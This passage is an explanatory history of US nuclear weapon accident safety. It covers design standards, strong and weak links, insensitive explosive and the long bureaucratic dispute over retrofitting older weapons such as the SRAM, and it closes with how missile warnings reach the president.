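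A damaged core might release a very small amount of nuclear energy, so the limits need a definition of "nuclear detonation". The handbook sets the threshold at the energy of four pounds of TNT. That figure appeared in a separate memorandum on one-point safety that Walske wrote in April 1968. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, a 1991 report to Congress by the Livermore physicist R. E. Kidder, reprints both texts.

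These limits were much stricter than the earlier ones. For a stored weapon above one kiloton, the 1957 report had recommended a limit of one in ten million over its life, a hundred times looser than Walske's one in a billion. If each of 10,000 weapons just met Walske's limit, the chance that any of them would explode in normal conditions during its lifetime would be one in 100,000. If thirty-two weapons had accidents and each just met the accident limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would be about one in 31,000.

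The letter has large gaps, however. It covers only malfunctions of the weapon's own parts when no arming signal has been sent, so it leaves out a crew member sending the signal by mistake or on purpose. It also sets no limit on the scattering of plutonium, which was the harm done at Palomares and Thule. In 1990 there was still no numerical standard for scattering, according to *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a report by three physicists to the House Armed Services Committee (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990).

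### One-point safety

Walske's April memorandum sets a limit for accidents that detonate the high explosive at a single point. Wherever that point is, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The weapon's nuclear design must meet this limit without a safing device.

Kidder thought the last condition should be reconsidered. Some warheads had a mechanical device that could prevent a nuclear yield even if the explosive went off at many points at once. A warhead that relied on such a device would break the rule, even though it could be safer than one that met the rule without it.

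To certify a design, engineers have to find the point at which a detonation would be most dangerous. When the United States suspended nuclear tests between 1958 and 1961, Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments on cores with reduced or less reactive nuclear material. The largest nuclear yield was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound of explosive. Later designers also used computer simulations, but until the late 1980s these worked in only two dimensions. Drell and colleagues reported that three-dimensional simulations showed the older ones had sometimes been misleading, and that some warheads in service were more likely to produce an accidental nuclear explosion than anyone had thought. Kidder considered even the new simulations too crude to certify a weapon. They could identify the worst point, but engineers still needed a nuclear test to find out what a detonation there would do.

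A crash can also set off the explosive at several points. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), a paper by a Sandia safety assessor, reports that designers had to evaluate this possibility and its consequences, but that there was still no numerical requirement for it. The nuclear weapons analyst Hans Kristensen told Physics Today that the laboratories have been trying to achieve two-point safety (*Take your pick*, 2020).

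### Keeping stray energy out

One-point safety does not help if stray current fires all the detonators together. Sandia's engineers had long assumed, for example, that soldered joints would melt in an accident and break the circuit, and that a short circuit would leave the weapon a dud. According to Plummer and Greenwood, they were relying on charred insulation and melted solder to act as a safety device. In 1968 Sandia set up a group to examine such assumptions. When its engineers burned and crushed parts, they found that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that circuit boards could melt and carry current to new places. They displayed the results in a "burned board room" for Sandia's managers and visitors from the Pentagon.

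By 1972, Sandia had developed the remedy, enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS). It first entered service in 1977, in a version of the B61 bomb. Its designers concentrated on one small region of the weapon and the few parts that protect it, and stopped trying to predict the path of stray current through a whole wrecked weapon.

Designers start by isolating the parts that a detonation needs, such as the unit that fires the detonators, inside a metal barrier that keeps out electrical energy, including lightning. A barrier with no openings would also keep out the arming signal and make the weapon useless, so the barrier has small openings, and a strong link closes each one.

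Incompatibility means that a strong link opens only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The arm/safe switch at Goldsboro needed only 28 volts, which any short circuit in the aircraft might have supplied. A strong link typically needs a sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds, and a wrong pulse usually locks the mechanism permanently. Random pulses would have about one chance in 16.8 million (2²⁴) of matching the sequence. Stray current is not random (alternating current, for instance, repeats itself), so engineers also check that the sequence does not resemble anything that occurs naturally. They avoid common voltages for the same reason.

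A weapon normally has two strong links, each operated by a different signal sequence. The signal for the intent strong link has to come from a person, and the weapon does not store it. The signal for the trajectory strong link usually comes from a unit inside the weapon that senses the motion of a proper flight. As at Goldsboro, an accidental drop can produce the same motion as a deliberate one, so preventing a detonation in that kind of accident may depend mostly on the intent link. These signals protect against accidents, unlike a PAL code, which is meant to prevent unauthorized use.

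Inoperability protects against accidents that destroy the barrier itself. No strong link can survive every fire, so designers make an essential part of the weapon, called the weak link, fail permanently before the strong link does. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores the energy for firing the detonators, built with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature.

Independence means that one fault should not defeat several safeguards at once. It also lets engineers multiply the safeguards' chances of failure, which is why Walske's two limits fit this kind of design. Weapons have at least three safety subsystems, each with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. In normal conditions all three are working, and the chance that all of them fail is about one in a billion. In an accident, engineers assume that the ordinary safety switch is lost, and the chance that the two remaining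 strong links both fail is about one in a million.

### A fire, step by step

Wolfgang illustrates the design with an accident in which a power line falls on a vehicle carrying a warhead and the vehicle's fuel then catches fire.

At first the danger is electrical. The accident has damaged the ordinary safety switch, and current reaches the barrier around the firing parts. The capacitor still works, so any current that got through could charge the weapon's firing unit. Only the two strong links prevent this. They are still cool and intact, and the current does not carry the signal sequence needed to close either one.

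The fire then heats everything. The capacitor melts first, so the firing unit can no longer store the energy it needs. The strong links soften later and may no longer hold, but any current that gets past them reaches a firing unit that can't work. Wolfgang compares parts like the capacitor to an ice cream bar and the strong links to a steel padlock.

The capacitor must fail before the strong links do. If the strong links failed first, there would be a period in which current could get in and the capacitor could still store it. Engineers call this the thermal race, and which part fails first depends on where the parts are as well as on their melting points.

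To see why, suppose (with invented figures) that the capacitor fails at 240°C and the strong links at 600°C, and that both start at 0°C. If the fire heats both by 20 degrees a minute, the capacitor fails after 12 minutes and the strong links after 30. But if flames hit the strong links directly and heat them by 60 degrees a minute, they fail after 10 minutes. A capacitor on the cooler side, warming by 15 degrees a minute, lasts 16 minutes, so the weapon has no working safeguard for six minutes.

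According to Plummer and Greenwood, the capacitor that served as the weak link was not always close to the earliest strong links, so a local hot spot could damage a strong link before the capacitor had failed. Designers now try to put the two parts side by side. The weak link must also be sturdy enough to survive decades of ordinary service, or the weapon won't work.

The cables to the detonators were also vulnerable. They have to leave the barrier around the firing unit, so in a violent crash stray current might reach them without passing through a strong link. Livermore therefore put a strong link at the detonator itself. A small explosive pellet sits out of line, and the detonator cannot set off the main charge until a mechanism turns the pellet into place. The pellet also serves as the weak link in a fire. This design restored the gap in the explosives that the wartime designers had given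 up, and by 1998 two types of weapon used it.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

The one-in-a-million figure for two strong links assumes that each fails in 1 of 1,000 accidents, independently of the other. Suppose instead that 1% of each link's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a manufacturing flaw or a very hot flame in the wrong place. Shared causes would then defeat both links in 10 of every million accidents (1% of 1 in 1,000), and independent failures would coincide in about 1 more (0.00099 × 0.00099). The total is about 11 in a million, or eleven times Walske's limit.

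| Chance that each link fails | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | About 11 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | About 101 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | About 1 in a million |

As the last row shows, if 1% of failures had a common cause, making each link ten times better would still only just meet the limit. Engineers may gain more by making the links different. Sandia therefore combines two types of mechanism, so that one flaw is less likely to affect both. Ideally each strong link would also have its own kind of weak link, but Plummer and Greenwood admit that designers do not always achieve this, because space is limited and few kinds of weak link are acceptable.

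Drell and colleagues accepted Sandia's figure of a failure rate better than one in a thousand for a single strong link over a very broad range of accidents. The published part of their report did not discuss causes that could make more than one link fail together. The one-in-a-million claim depends at least as much on the links failing independently as on the quality of each link, and independence is harder to measure.

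### Arguing from physics instead of tests

By the statistics used for the accident record, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that a strong link's failure rate is no more than one in a thousand, and about three million for one in a million. Wolfgang's estimate is lower, at tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but that is still far more than the factories would ever make for the weapons themselves. This is partly why designers divide the requirement among several safeguards.

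Donnell writes that it is impossible to "test-in" safety. Testing destroys the hardware, costs too much and needs facilities that do not exist for some conditions. No number of tests could cover every possible accident. Even 3,000 tests in a fuel fire, for example, would show little about a crash followed by a fire.

Designers rely on what Donnell calls first principles of physics and chemistry, such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and strength. If the capacitor melts at a lower temperature than the strong link, and the two parts heat up together, any fire that ruins the strong link must already have ruined the capacitor. Engineers do not need to know how the fire started, how long it burned or how often such fires occur. The argument works only if the safety parts are few and passive, meaning they need no power or human action to protect the weapon. Engineers then use computer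 models and a limited number of physical tests to check whether real hardware behaves as the argument assumes.

The factory applies extra checks to safety-critical parts to make sure they are built as designed, and engineers take some weapons out of service for destructive tests. Reviewers from outside the design team also challenge the designers' case. According to Plummer and Greenwood, they list where a weapon departs from the principles rather than declaring it safe or unsafe. Donnell concedes that some parts of every design fall short.

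This is better evidence than a thirty-year record without a nuclear explosion, because it gives a reason to expect the next accident to end the same way. But it does not establish a risk of one in a million, which Drell and colleagues called "physically impossible" to confirm for all contingencies. The argument also depends on engineers having thought of the right assumptions, and Weaver points out that most engineers in the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe.

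### Explosives that are hard to set off

ENDS does not stop the high explosive from detonating when it burns or hits the ground. One-point safety should then prevent a nuclear yield, but the blast still scatters plutonium. A detonation turns the plutonium into much finer dust than a fire does, and finer dust travels farther and lodges in the lungs. Drell and colleagues estimated that a detonation could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind, compared with about one square kilometre if the weapon only burned, and that cleaning up after a detonation would cost half a billion dollars or more.

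Insensitive high explosive, based on a compound called TATB, makes a detonation much less likely. Livermore gave the panel these approximate figures. (A kilobar is about a thousand times the pressure of the atmosphere.)

| | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Impact speed needed to detonate it | 100 mph | 1,200–1,300 mph |
| Shock pressure needed to detonate it | 20 kilobars | 90 kilobars |
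| Smallest charge that can detonate it | A thousandth of an ounce | More than 4 ounces |
| Thickness below which a detonation dies out | A tenth of an inch | Half an inch |

The bomber at Thule hit the ice at close to the speed of sound, which is about 700 mph in that cold. That is seven times the speed at which conventional explosive can detonate on impact, but well below the threshold for insensitive explosive. An impact above the threshold does not always cause a detonation. For example, the free-falling bomb at Goldsboro contained conventional explosive and buried itself in a field without detonating.

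NNSA's *W78 Replacement Program (W87-1)* (2018), a report to Congress, calls insensitive explosive the greatest single improvement possible in a weapon's safety. The agency was defending an expensive new warhead, but Drell and colleagues had said much the same in 1990 about the danger of scattering plutonium. Insensitive explosive also makes factory work easier. At the Pantex plant in Texas, workers handle weapons with conventional explosive one at a time in special cells that would collapse to contain a blast. Several weapons with insensitive explosive can share a larger bay, which NNSA thinks could double the rate of work.

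The drawback of insensitive explosive is that it has only about two-thirds the energy of conventional explosive, pound for pound. To replace 40 pounds of conventional explosive, a designer must find room for about 60 pounds of the insensitive kind.

A fire can release plutonium even if nothing detonates. A fire-resistant pit encloses the plutonium in a metal shell with a high melting point, which is meant to contain the plutonium if it melts, for several hours in a jet-fuel fire of about 1,000°C. The shell may fail in burning rocket propellant, which can reach 2,000°C, and it is useless if the high explosive detonates. Fire-resistant pits therefore add the most safety to bombs and cruise missiles that already have insensitive explosive.

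Drell and colleagues wanted fire-resistant pits in every weapon loaded on an aircraft. Kidder disagreed, because this would mean rebuilding large numbers of bombs and missiles and conducting at least one nuclear test for each of five types. He proposed banning the transport of nuclear weapons by air in peacetime and keeping loaded aircraft away from active runways, refuelling and engine starts. His proposal would have been cheaper and would have prevented some accidents altogether. But it would also have restricted the bombers on alert and, unlike a fire-resistant pit, would have depended on people following rules in a crisis.

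### The price of a safer Trident warhead

Space and weight are scarcest on a missile. In 1983 the Pentagon and the Department of Energy agreed to use insensitive explosive in new weapons unless military requirements ruled it out. In the same year officials chose conventional explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's new submarine missile, the Trident II. They wanted the missile to carry eight warheads to its full range. With insensitive explosive, according to Drell and colleagues, the Navy would have had to accept one of the following:

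- a modest cut in the explosive yield of each warhead;
- a cut of perhaps 10% in range, which would have meant fewer targets within reach or a smaller area of sea for the submarines to hide in;
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

The officials judged the gain in safety too small to justify any of these. A submarine's warheads are at sea much of the time, far from runways and towns. That is a reasonable argument while the submarine is on patrol, but a weaker one in port, where crews load the missiles.

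The missile's design made loading more dangerous. Its designers placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor to save length. They also chose a propellant that can detonate, because it gives about 4% more thrust for each pound burned. A safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the missile's range by 100 to 150 nautical miles, less than 4% of the maximum. If a crew dropped a missile and the motor detonated, fragments could strike the warheads from the side at several points. One-point safety does not cover that case, and Drell and colleagues could not rule out a nuclear yield. They asked for more data, because nobody had made a credible estimate of the probability.

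The Navy then changed the loading procedure so that crews now attach the warheads after the missile is in its tube, which means a dropped missile has no warheads on it. Kidder thought this greatly reduced the risk but did not make up for the lack of insensitive explosive. He also pointed out that the older W76 warhead had the same problem and was in service in far larger numbers.

The original reason for the choice has largely disappeared. A Trident II can still carry eight warheads but, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, usually carries four or five, which leaves room for bulkier ones. But the warheads still use conventional explosive. Kidder estimated that converting one to insensitive explosive would take about six nuclear tests, and the United States has not tested since 1992. In 2015 the council that oversees the arsenal decided to renew the W88's ageing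 explosive, and Los Alamos National Laboratory replaced it with fresh conventional explosive. In December 2025 NNSA announced the last of these refurbished warheads, which also have a new lightning arrestor.

### What the stockpile has and lacks

According to Wolfgang, all modern American weapons follow the ENDS principles, though the older ones use older parts. The handbook says that every warhead meets the numerical limits but that not every type has every safety feature. The limits cover only nuclear yield, so a warhead that meets them could still scatter plutonium in a crash.

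The table combines Kidder's grades from 1991 with later official statements. The column on fire-resistant pits is the least certain, but refurbished weapons have often had to reuse their old nuclear parts.

| Weapon | Carried by | ENDS | Insensitive explosive | Fire-resistant pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W76 | Trident II | Yes | No | No |
| W88 | Trident II | Yes | No | No |
| W78 | Minuteman III | Yes | No | No |
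| W87 | Minuteman III | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B61 | Aircraft | Yes | Yes | Not in 1991 |
| W80-1 | Air-launched cruise missile | Yes | Yes | Not in 1991 |

The two Trident warheads alone make up about two-thirds of the deployed force, according to an NNSA fact sheet (2023). Most deployed American warheads therefore still contain conventional explosive. Weapons carried by aircraft have had most of the accidents, and they are better protected.

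Cost now limits improvements more than military requirements do. The B61-12, the latest refurbishment of the B61 bomb, includes new strong and weak links, but Weaver reports that officials dropped more substantial safety proposals because of cost and time. Outside specialists at a 2012 workshop saw command and control and cyber security as more serious problems than the safety of existing warheads, which few of them were greatly worried about.

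An official of GAO, the audit agency of Congress, explained that the W78 presents a more immediate hazard than the submarine warheads because the Air Force drives it along rural roads to its silos. Insensitive explosive would be hard to fit into the W78's present shell. Its replacement, the W87-1, will have a larger shell and insensitive explosive. In 2018 NNSA estimated that the W87-1 would cost $8.6–14.8 billion, against $8.5–14.3 billion for refurbishing the W78 with conventional explosive. The W87-1 estimate understates the extra cost of the safer warhead because it leaves out the cost of making new plutonium pits. According to GAO, the estimate includes $0.9–1.5 billion for safety and security features beyond the minimum requirements.

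Neither the W87-1 nor the Navy's planned W93 has reached production. The Department of Energy's (2025) budget request for fiscal 2026 listed the W87-1 in development engineering and the W93 in an earlier stage of design and cost studies. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the W93 will use insensitive explosive. In 2020, NNSA did not expect the W93 to enter the arsenal until 2034, about half a century after officials chose conventional explosive for the W88.

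## Why did weapons known to be less safe stay in service until 1990?

Sandia developed enhanced nuclear detonation safety by 1972 and soon made it the standard for new weapons. At the start of 1990, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had it, and only 25% had insensitive explosive. Both figures come from *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the House Armed Services Committee's printing of the report by Drell and colleagues. Bombers on ground alert still carried weapons that predated both improvements.

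The fullest account of the delay is by Stevens, who managed Sandia's nuclear safety department until 1985 and took part in the campaign to replace or modify the older weapons. He admits that his version is opinionated and that others would tell it differently. Some of the original letters are also public because Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints them.

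### A briefing and a letter

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed what the laboratory's tests on burned and crushed parts meant for weapons already in service. He concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft posed a high safety risk, and proposed fitting the new safety devices to four types of bomb. Glenn Fowler, the vice president he reported to, agreed and arranged for Sandia's senior managers to hear the proposal in February 1974.

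According to Stevens, their reactions ranged from indifference to opposition. Two other vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, led the opposition. They argued that a retrofit would make Sandia's earlier work look imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the laboratory should spend its resources on research. Their view prevailed. In April, Fowler and Peurifoy approached Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the weapons programme at the Atomic Energy Commission. He and his staff listened but did not take up the proposal, so the two men decided to put their concerns on record.

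In the letter to Graves that he signed on 15 November 1974, Fowler explained that designers had expected most aircraft weapons to spend long periods in storage bunkers and only short periods in transit. From the early 1960s, however, the services had kept many of them on alert. In an accident, the existing safety switches might not stay safe, stray voltage might operate them, or current might bypass them through charred plastic or melted solder. Every aircraft weapon in the stockpile fell short of the standards of the time, and Fowler proposed to deal with them over about ten years.

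| Weapon | Type | Fowler's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| W25 (Genie) | Air-defence missile | Retire or retrofit |
| W28 (Hound Dog) | Long-range missile for bombers | Retire or retrofit |
| W69 (SRAM) | Short-range missile for bombers | Retire or retrofit |
| W72 (Walleye) | Guided glide bomb | Retire or retrofit |
| B53 | Large strategic bomb | Retire or retrofit |
| B57, anti-submarine version | Depth bomb | Retire or retrofit |
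| B61, first three versions | Bomb | Retire or retrofit |
| B28, EX and RE versions | Bomb | Replace with newer B61s and the planned B77 |
| B28, FI version | Strategic bomb | Replace with the B77 |
| B43 | Bomb | Replace with newer B61s and the B77 |
| B57, tactical version | Bomb | Replace with another planned bomb |

According to Stevens, Fowler also wanted the secretary of defence to be told of the risk of keeping these weapons on ground alert. He wanted the commission to recommend a restriction that needed no new hardware. Until the weapons were fixed, such alerts would be limited to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

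### The burned boards

Some people at the Pentagon called this the "Halloween letter" because it reportedly shocked Donald Cotter, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, who had worked at Sandia. Cotter and Graves came to the laboratory to see the evidence. Stan Spray, who led the design work on the new safety devices, showed them weapon parts that had burned or been crushed in tests and real accidents. According to Stevens, both men reacted angrily. But Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, soon acted to make insensitive explosive mandatory for the B77, the only new weapon then in development.

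Spray's presentation became known as the burned-board briefing. Sandia had given it about 245 times by mid-1985, although only about 800 people from outside Sandia had attended by that year. By 1990 some 5,000 people had seen it, including secretaries of the armed services and senior officers.

The boards showed that engineers could not predict how a burning weapon would behave, but not that any particular weapon would explode, so a sceptical general could leave unconvinced. Demonstrating a specific flaw had worked better in an earlier dispute over the Polaris submarine missile. In 1970 Richard Shay, a safety reviewer for the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the metal shields around the launch circuits. The other reviewers eventually withdrew their support, but Shay demonstrated how easily someone could get through a shield. The Pentagon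 then required the Navy to change equipment and procedures throughout the fleet, at a cost of millions of dollars.

### Studies and postponements

The government responded to Fowler's letter mainly with a joint study of the safety of the whole arsenal, which began in May 1975. Stevens regards most of the response as a delay, with the demand for detailed studies as a pretext, though he praises the technical quality of this one. Brodie, who had retired from the Air Force and joined Sandia, used the study's results in 1977 to draw up a schedule of retirements, retrofits and replacements. The Department of Energy sent a version of the schedule to the Pentagon in 1978.

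Cotter's successor, James Wade, replied on 20 March 1979 in a letter that Sandia National Laboratories reprinted. He strongly supported the goal but gave first priority to putting modern safety features in new weapons. He was willing to accept retrofits if they did not interfere with new production. By Stevens's count, the Pentagon accepted only two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more study of ten systems and excluded seventeen.

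One of the seventeen was the SRAM, a nuclear missile that B-52s carried on ground alert. Wade wrote in his letter that the Air Force was still reviewing whether a safety modification was feasible, and that a study of a newer missile, the ASALM, was under way. The ASALM never entered service.

Even the accepted retrofits moved slowly. Sandia began designing a safety kit for the B28FI bomb in April 1979, but a shortage of production money delayed the project by a year, and the factory did not expect to ship the first kit until April 1983. For the W31, a warhead used on two Army missiles, a joint group tried to settle the government's differences in September 1979, but the Army staff did not respond until October 1980. In 1985 a presidential task group under Judge William Clark noted that the technical means of improving safety had existed since 1973 and called it "distressing" that the government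 had not begun modifying weapons until 1984.

The campaign had some success in the meantime. After the accidents at Grand Forks and Damascus in September 1980, the Air Force's inspector general, Howard Leaf, listened to Peurifoy. Stevens credits Leaf's interest with better firefighting at bomber bases and changes to how crews started the engines of B-52s on alert. Both measures reduced the risk from a fire like the one at Grand Forks, but the SRAM stayed on the bombers.

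### How the SRAM came off alert

Early in 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, wrote to Troy Wade, the Department of Energy's acting head of defence programmes. (A different Wade had answered the retrofit proposal.) Peurifoy wanted the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior joint body of the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, to come to Sandia for a briefing on the older weapons, but he received no reply.

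That July a Department of Energy review panel led by Gordon Moe concluded that "attention to safety has waned". It warned that the potential for an accident would remain unacceptably high until the government resolved the issues experts had raised. The panel was not wholly independent of the campaign, since Peurifoy was its technical adviser and Stevens was a consultant.

Sandia's management was more cautious. In early 1989, in one of his last acts as president of the laboratory, Irwin Welber signed a letter about the older weapons, which also went unanswered. He had softened the draft and sent it to Troy Wade instead of a more senior official, to keep on good terms with the office he reported to.

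The issue reached the top of the government largely by chance. On 26 April 1989 Senator John Glenn of Ohio, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, spent half a day at Sandia. After hearing Peurifoy's briefing, he asked whether anyone had told the new energy secretary, Admiral James Watkins. Glenn was about to visit a nuclear plant with Watkins and said he would raise the issue then. The government then rehired Moe to brief Watkins and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney.

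Moe insisted that Peurifoy be there. According to Stevens, Peurifoy's immediate superior refused to approve the travel money, and Al Narath, now Sandia's president, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting that day. Narath, who had helped defeat the retrofit proposal in 1974, let him make the trip after some discussion.

The Pentagon still kept the missile on alert. In the spring of 1990, members of Congress questioned the directors of the three weapons laboratories about it, and all three expressed concern. On 25 May R. Jeffrey Smith reported in the *Washington Post* that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missiles on the bombers. On 8 June Cheney ordered their temporary removal. In July a joint safety study found the missile's safety inadequate, and on 9 December, more than fifteen years after Fowler had named the missile in his letter, Cheney permanently banned loading it in peacetime.

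Stevens gives Moe and Peurifoy most of the credit for this and dismisses the idea that the laboratory directors brought it about. His own chronology suggests publicity mattered at least as much. Cheney's department had heard the technical case by the autumn of 1989, but he acted only after the newspaper report and the questions in Congress.

Drell's panel, which the House Armed Services Committee had set up in June, reported in December. It described two accidents that might set off a SRAM's explosive or even cause a nuclear explosion: a fire while crews practised starting their engines, and another aircraft crashing into the loaded bombers near the runway. It also warned that Cheney's order left the missiles in the war reserve, so crews would load them in a crisis, when people would be under the greatest stress.

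### Were the objections reasonable?

The worry about admitting past error was the weakest objection, because Fowler's letter did not require Sandia to admit any. He wrote that designers had met the requirements of their time and that the services had since changed how they used the weapons. This was fair but tactful, since it left out Sandia's mistaken assumption that burned circuits would fail harmlessly.

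Relying on replacements made more sense, because a retrofit adds little safety if the weapon will soon be retired. The B28FI kit needed about four years from the start of design to the first planned delivery. If a replacement had been due in five years, a similar kit would have given only one year of extra safety. But the SRAM stayed on alert for more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter, so a four-year retrofit begun at once could have made it safer for more than eleven of them.

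Fowler's plan also depended on new weapons, including the B77, which the government cancelled in December 1977 because of its cost. That cancellation is a reason to judge a replacement plan by how often such plans are delayed or fail, rather than by its official delivery date. The Drell panel found that many older weapons had stayed in the arsenal because officials were expecting new ones.

New weapons were not always as safe as expected. F-4 fighters were to carry the B61-5 bomb, the first with the new safety devices, but could not send its special arming signal. The Air Force therefore had Sandia add a switch that bypassed one of the bomb's two safety devices, and wanted crews to leave the bypass on throughout ground alert. Sandia objected in December 1977. During the previous four years, stray voltages from F-4s had reached bombs several times and had once operated a bomb's safety component.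 The Department of Energy's weapons office responded by telling Sandia to stop writing to it directly. Stevens believes Sandia pursued the dispute no further because the F-4s would soon stop carrying nuclear weapons.

Cost limited retrofits, which competed with new weapons for money, engineers and factory space. The Department of Energy tried to economise by fitting kits only to the B28FI bombs that stood alert. But some proposed measures needed hardly any hardware. In the plan that Sandia National Laboratories reprinted, Brodie suggested taking the B53 off normal peacetime alert and forbidding crews to load the Genie in peacetime. Cheney used the same kind of measure for the SRAM, and the government could have done so in 1974. So although cost explains why the government did not modify the SRAM, it does not explain why the missile stayed on the bombers.

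The military had a better argument for keeping the missile on its bombers. A bomber without its missiles would have contributed less to retaliation after a surprise attack, and no accident had scattered plutonium from an American weapon since Thule. The case for removing the missile rested on accidents that had not happened and on weapons whose behaviour nobody could predict. Officers could reasonably ask for better evidence before giving up a capability to reduce a risk of unknown size.

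But the need to keep forces ready could also be a reason to make weapons safer. A paper on modernising the arsenal, written in April 1975 and reprinted with Fowler's letter, warned that after an accidental nuclear explosion the government might restrict the alert force far more severely than any safety programme would. The paper pointed out that the accidents at Palomares and Thule had already ended airborne alert.

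By 1990 the Cold War was ending, so the military had less need for the SRAM. This helps to explain why Cheney could act so quickly, but it does not show that keeping the missile on every alert bomber had been necessary until then. Fowler had asked for exceptions where national security absolutely required them. Stevens's account gives no sign that officials ever weighed the risk against the need for each mission in that way.

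### Doubts about the danger

Some experts thought the danger was exaggerated. In 1981 Leaf asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to check Sandia's claim that older weapons would behave unpredictably in severe accidents. Smith replied that their behaviour was highly predictable. He argued that damaged circuits would send current to ground and leave the weapon inoperable, so he considered this a reliability problem, not a safety problem. Stevens calls this view "incredibly naive".

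Smith may well have been right about most accidents, but rare exceptions could still have put a weapon over the limit that Walske set in 1968. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 burned weapons went dead, as he expected, and that only one in a hundred of the others produced a nuclear explosion. The chance of an explosion would be one in 100,000 per accident, ten times the limit. To show that a weapon met the limit, Smith needed to rule out the rare cases, and the burned boards showed that current sometimes took a new path.

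Sandia had the opposite difficulty, because it could not say how dangerous a weapon was if it could not predict how the weapon would behave. Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons in the late 1980s, insisted that the joint study of the SRAM estimate the probabilities. The Department of Energy had long argued that such estimates were meaningless for weapons of this kind. The study's figures, published in July 1990, nevertheless supported the Energy Department's view that the missile was not safe enough. Sandia's risk specialists had done much of the work, so the study was not an entirely independent check.

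The House Armed Services Committee's panel thought the government had misplaced the burden of proof. It argued that when a weapon's safety was disputed, officials should have to show that the weapon was safe, and should not be satisfied with a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. Under that rule, the burned boards would have been enough to take the SRAM off alert until someone could explain how it would behave in a fire. But a critic could also use the rule to hold up a useful weapon merely by pointing to something that nobody knows. The panel did not propose absolute safety, and accepted that officials would also have to weigh military needs.

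The panel also found that the people responsible for safety were in a weak position to win arguments. For more than three years, the Department of Energy's top weapons post had been vacant or had only an acting head. The law required the chair of the new joint committee on weapon safety to be a serving officer, at that time a one-star admiral. Most of the other members were also serving officers, some with two stars, so pressing a safety objection could endanger the chair's career. The panel recommended letting civilians chair the committee and creating separate "red teams" to look for faults in each weapon, with the right to take a dispute as far as the two cabinet secretaries.

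### Safety as an argument for new weapons and tests

The safety campaign was linked to new weapons from the start. Fowler ended his 1974 letter by suggesting that the urgency of the safety problem might speed up a broader plan to modernise the arsenal. In November 1977 Peurifoy circulated Brodie's study, partly as background for work on a proposed ban on nuclear tests. He told colleagues that the country could either refurbish its existing weapons on a large scale, or modernise its forces and avoid spending resources on "less capable" weapons.

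Safety could also count against a new weapon. When the B77 became too expensive, Livermore blamed the new safety devices. According to Stevens, later reviews traced the cost to the many new technologies throughout the bomb.

The Drell panel wanted existing weapons made safer, and it asked the laboratories to compete to design new warheads that were as safe as physically possible. It favoured keeping two independent design teams, supported by computer simulations and nuclear tests. It thought the government could pay for this by changing its priorities, without a larger weapons programme.

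Only some safety improvements required nuclear tests. The electrical retrofits mainly replaced switches and power supplies and left the nuclear explosive unchanged. Switching to insensitive explosive alters the nuclear explosive, and Kidder expected this to require several tests for a Trident warhead. The safety argument for testing was therefore stronger for preventing plutonium from scattering than for preventing stray current from setting off a bomb. The most urgent case, the SRAM on alert bombers, could be addressed by ordering the missiles unloaded, which required neither a test nor a new warhead.

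In 1991 Kidder recommended a joint programme to bring the whole arsenal up to modern safety standards by 1996, as part of the government's preparations for a test ban. He accepted that some tests were needed but did not see this as a reason to keep testing indefinitely. Testing stopped in 1992, before such a programme could have been completed.

In 1994 Drell and Peurifoy wrote a paper on the technical issues of a permanent ban, including weapon safety. Stevens, who reviewed a draft, expected people to one day see the paper as the cornerstone of "stockpile stewardship", the policy that became the main justification for supporting the weapons programme after the Cold War.

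## How could a false alarm start a nuclear war?

Coded locks and strong links offer no protection when a president believes a false report of an attack and orders retaliation, because the order is genuine. The safeguards against that are accurate sensors, officers who can recognise an error, and enough time for the president to wait.

### From sensor to launch

American warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and minutes later ground radars pick up the missile itself. The two instruments measure different physical effects, so officers can check one against the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes the procedure for evaluating a warning at that time. Duty officers at four command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, held a "missile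 display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers, who could start protecting the forces. The president joined only at the third stage, the "missile attack conference".

In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 first-stage conferences about possible threats to North America, or about two a week. Four alarms reached the second stage, and no alarm had ever reached the third.

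Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, gives times for the later steps.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites see the exhaust, then radars track the missile | Shortly after launch, then several minutes |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Minutes |
| Conference | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | As little as 30 seconds |
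| Decision | The president chooses whether and how to respond | Six minutes or less |
| Order | The Pentagon checks the president's code and sends the order | About two minutes |
| Firing | Crews of land-based missiles check the order and launch | Little more than a minute |

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs would help authenticate the order but is not in the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

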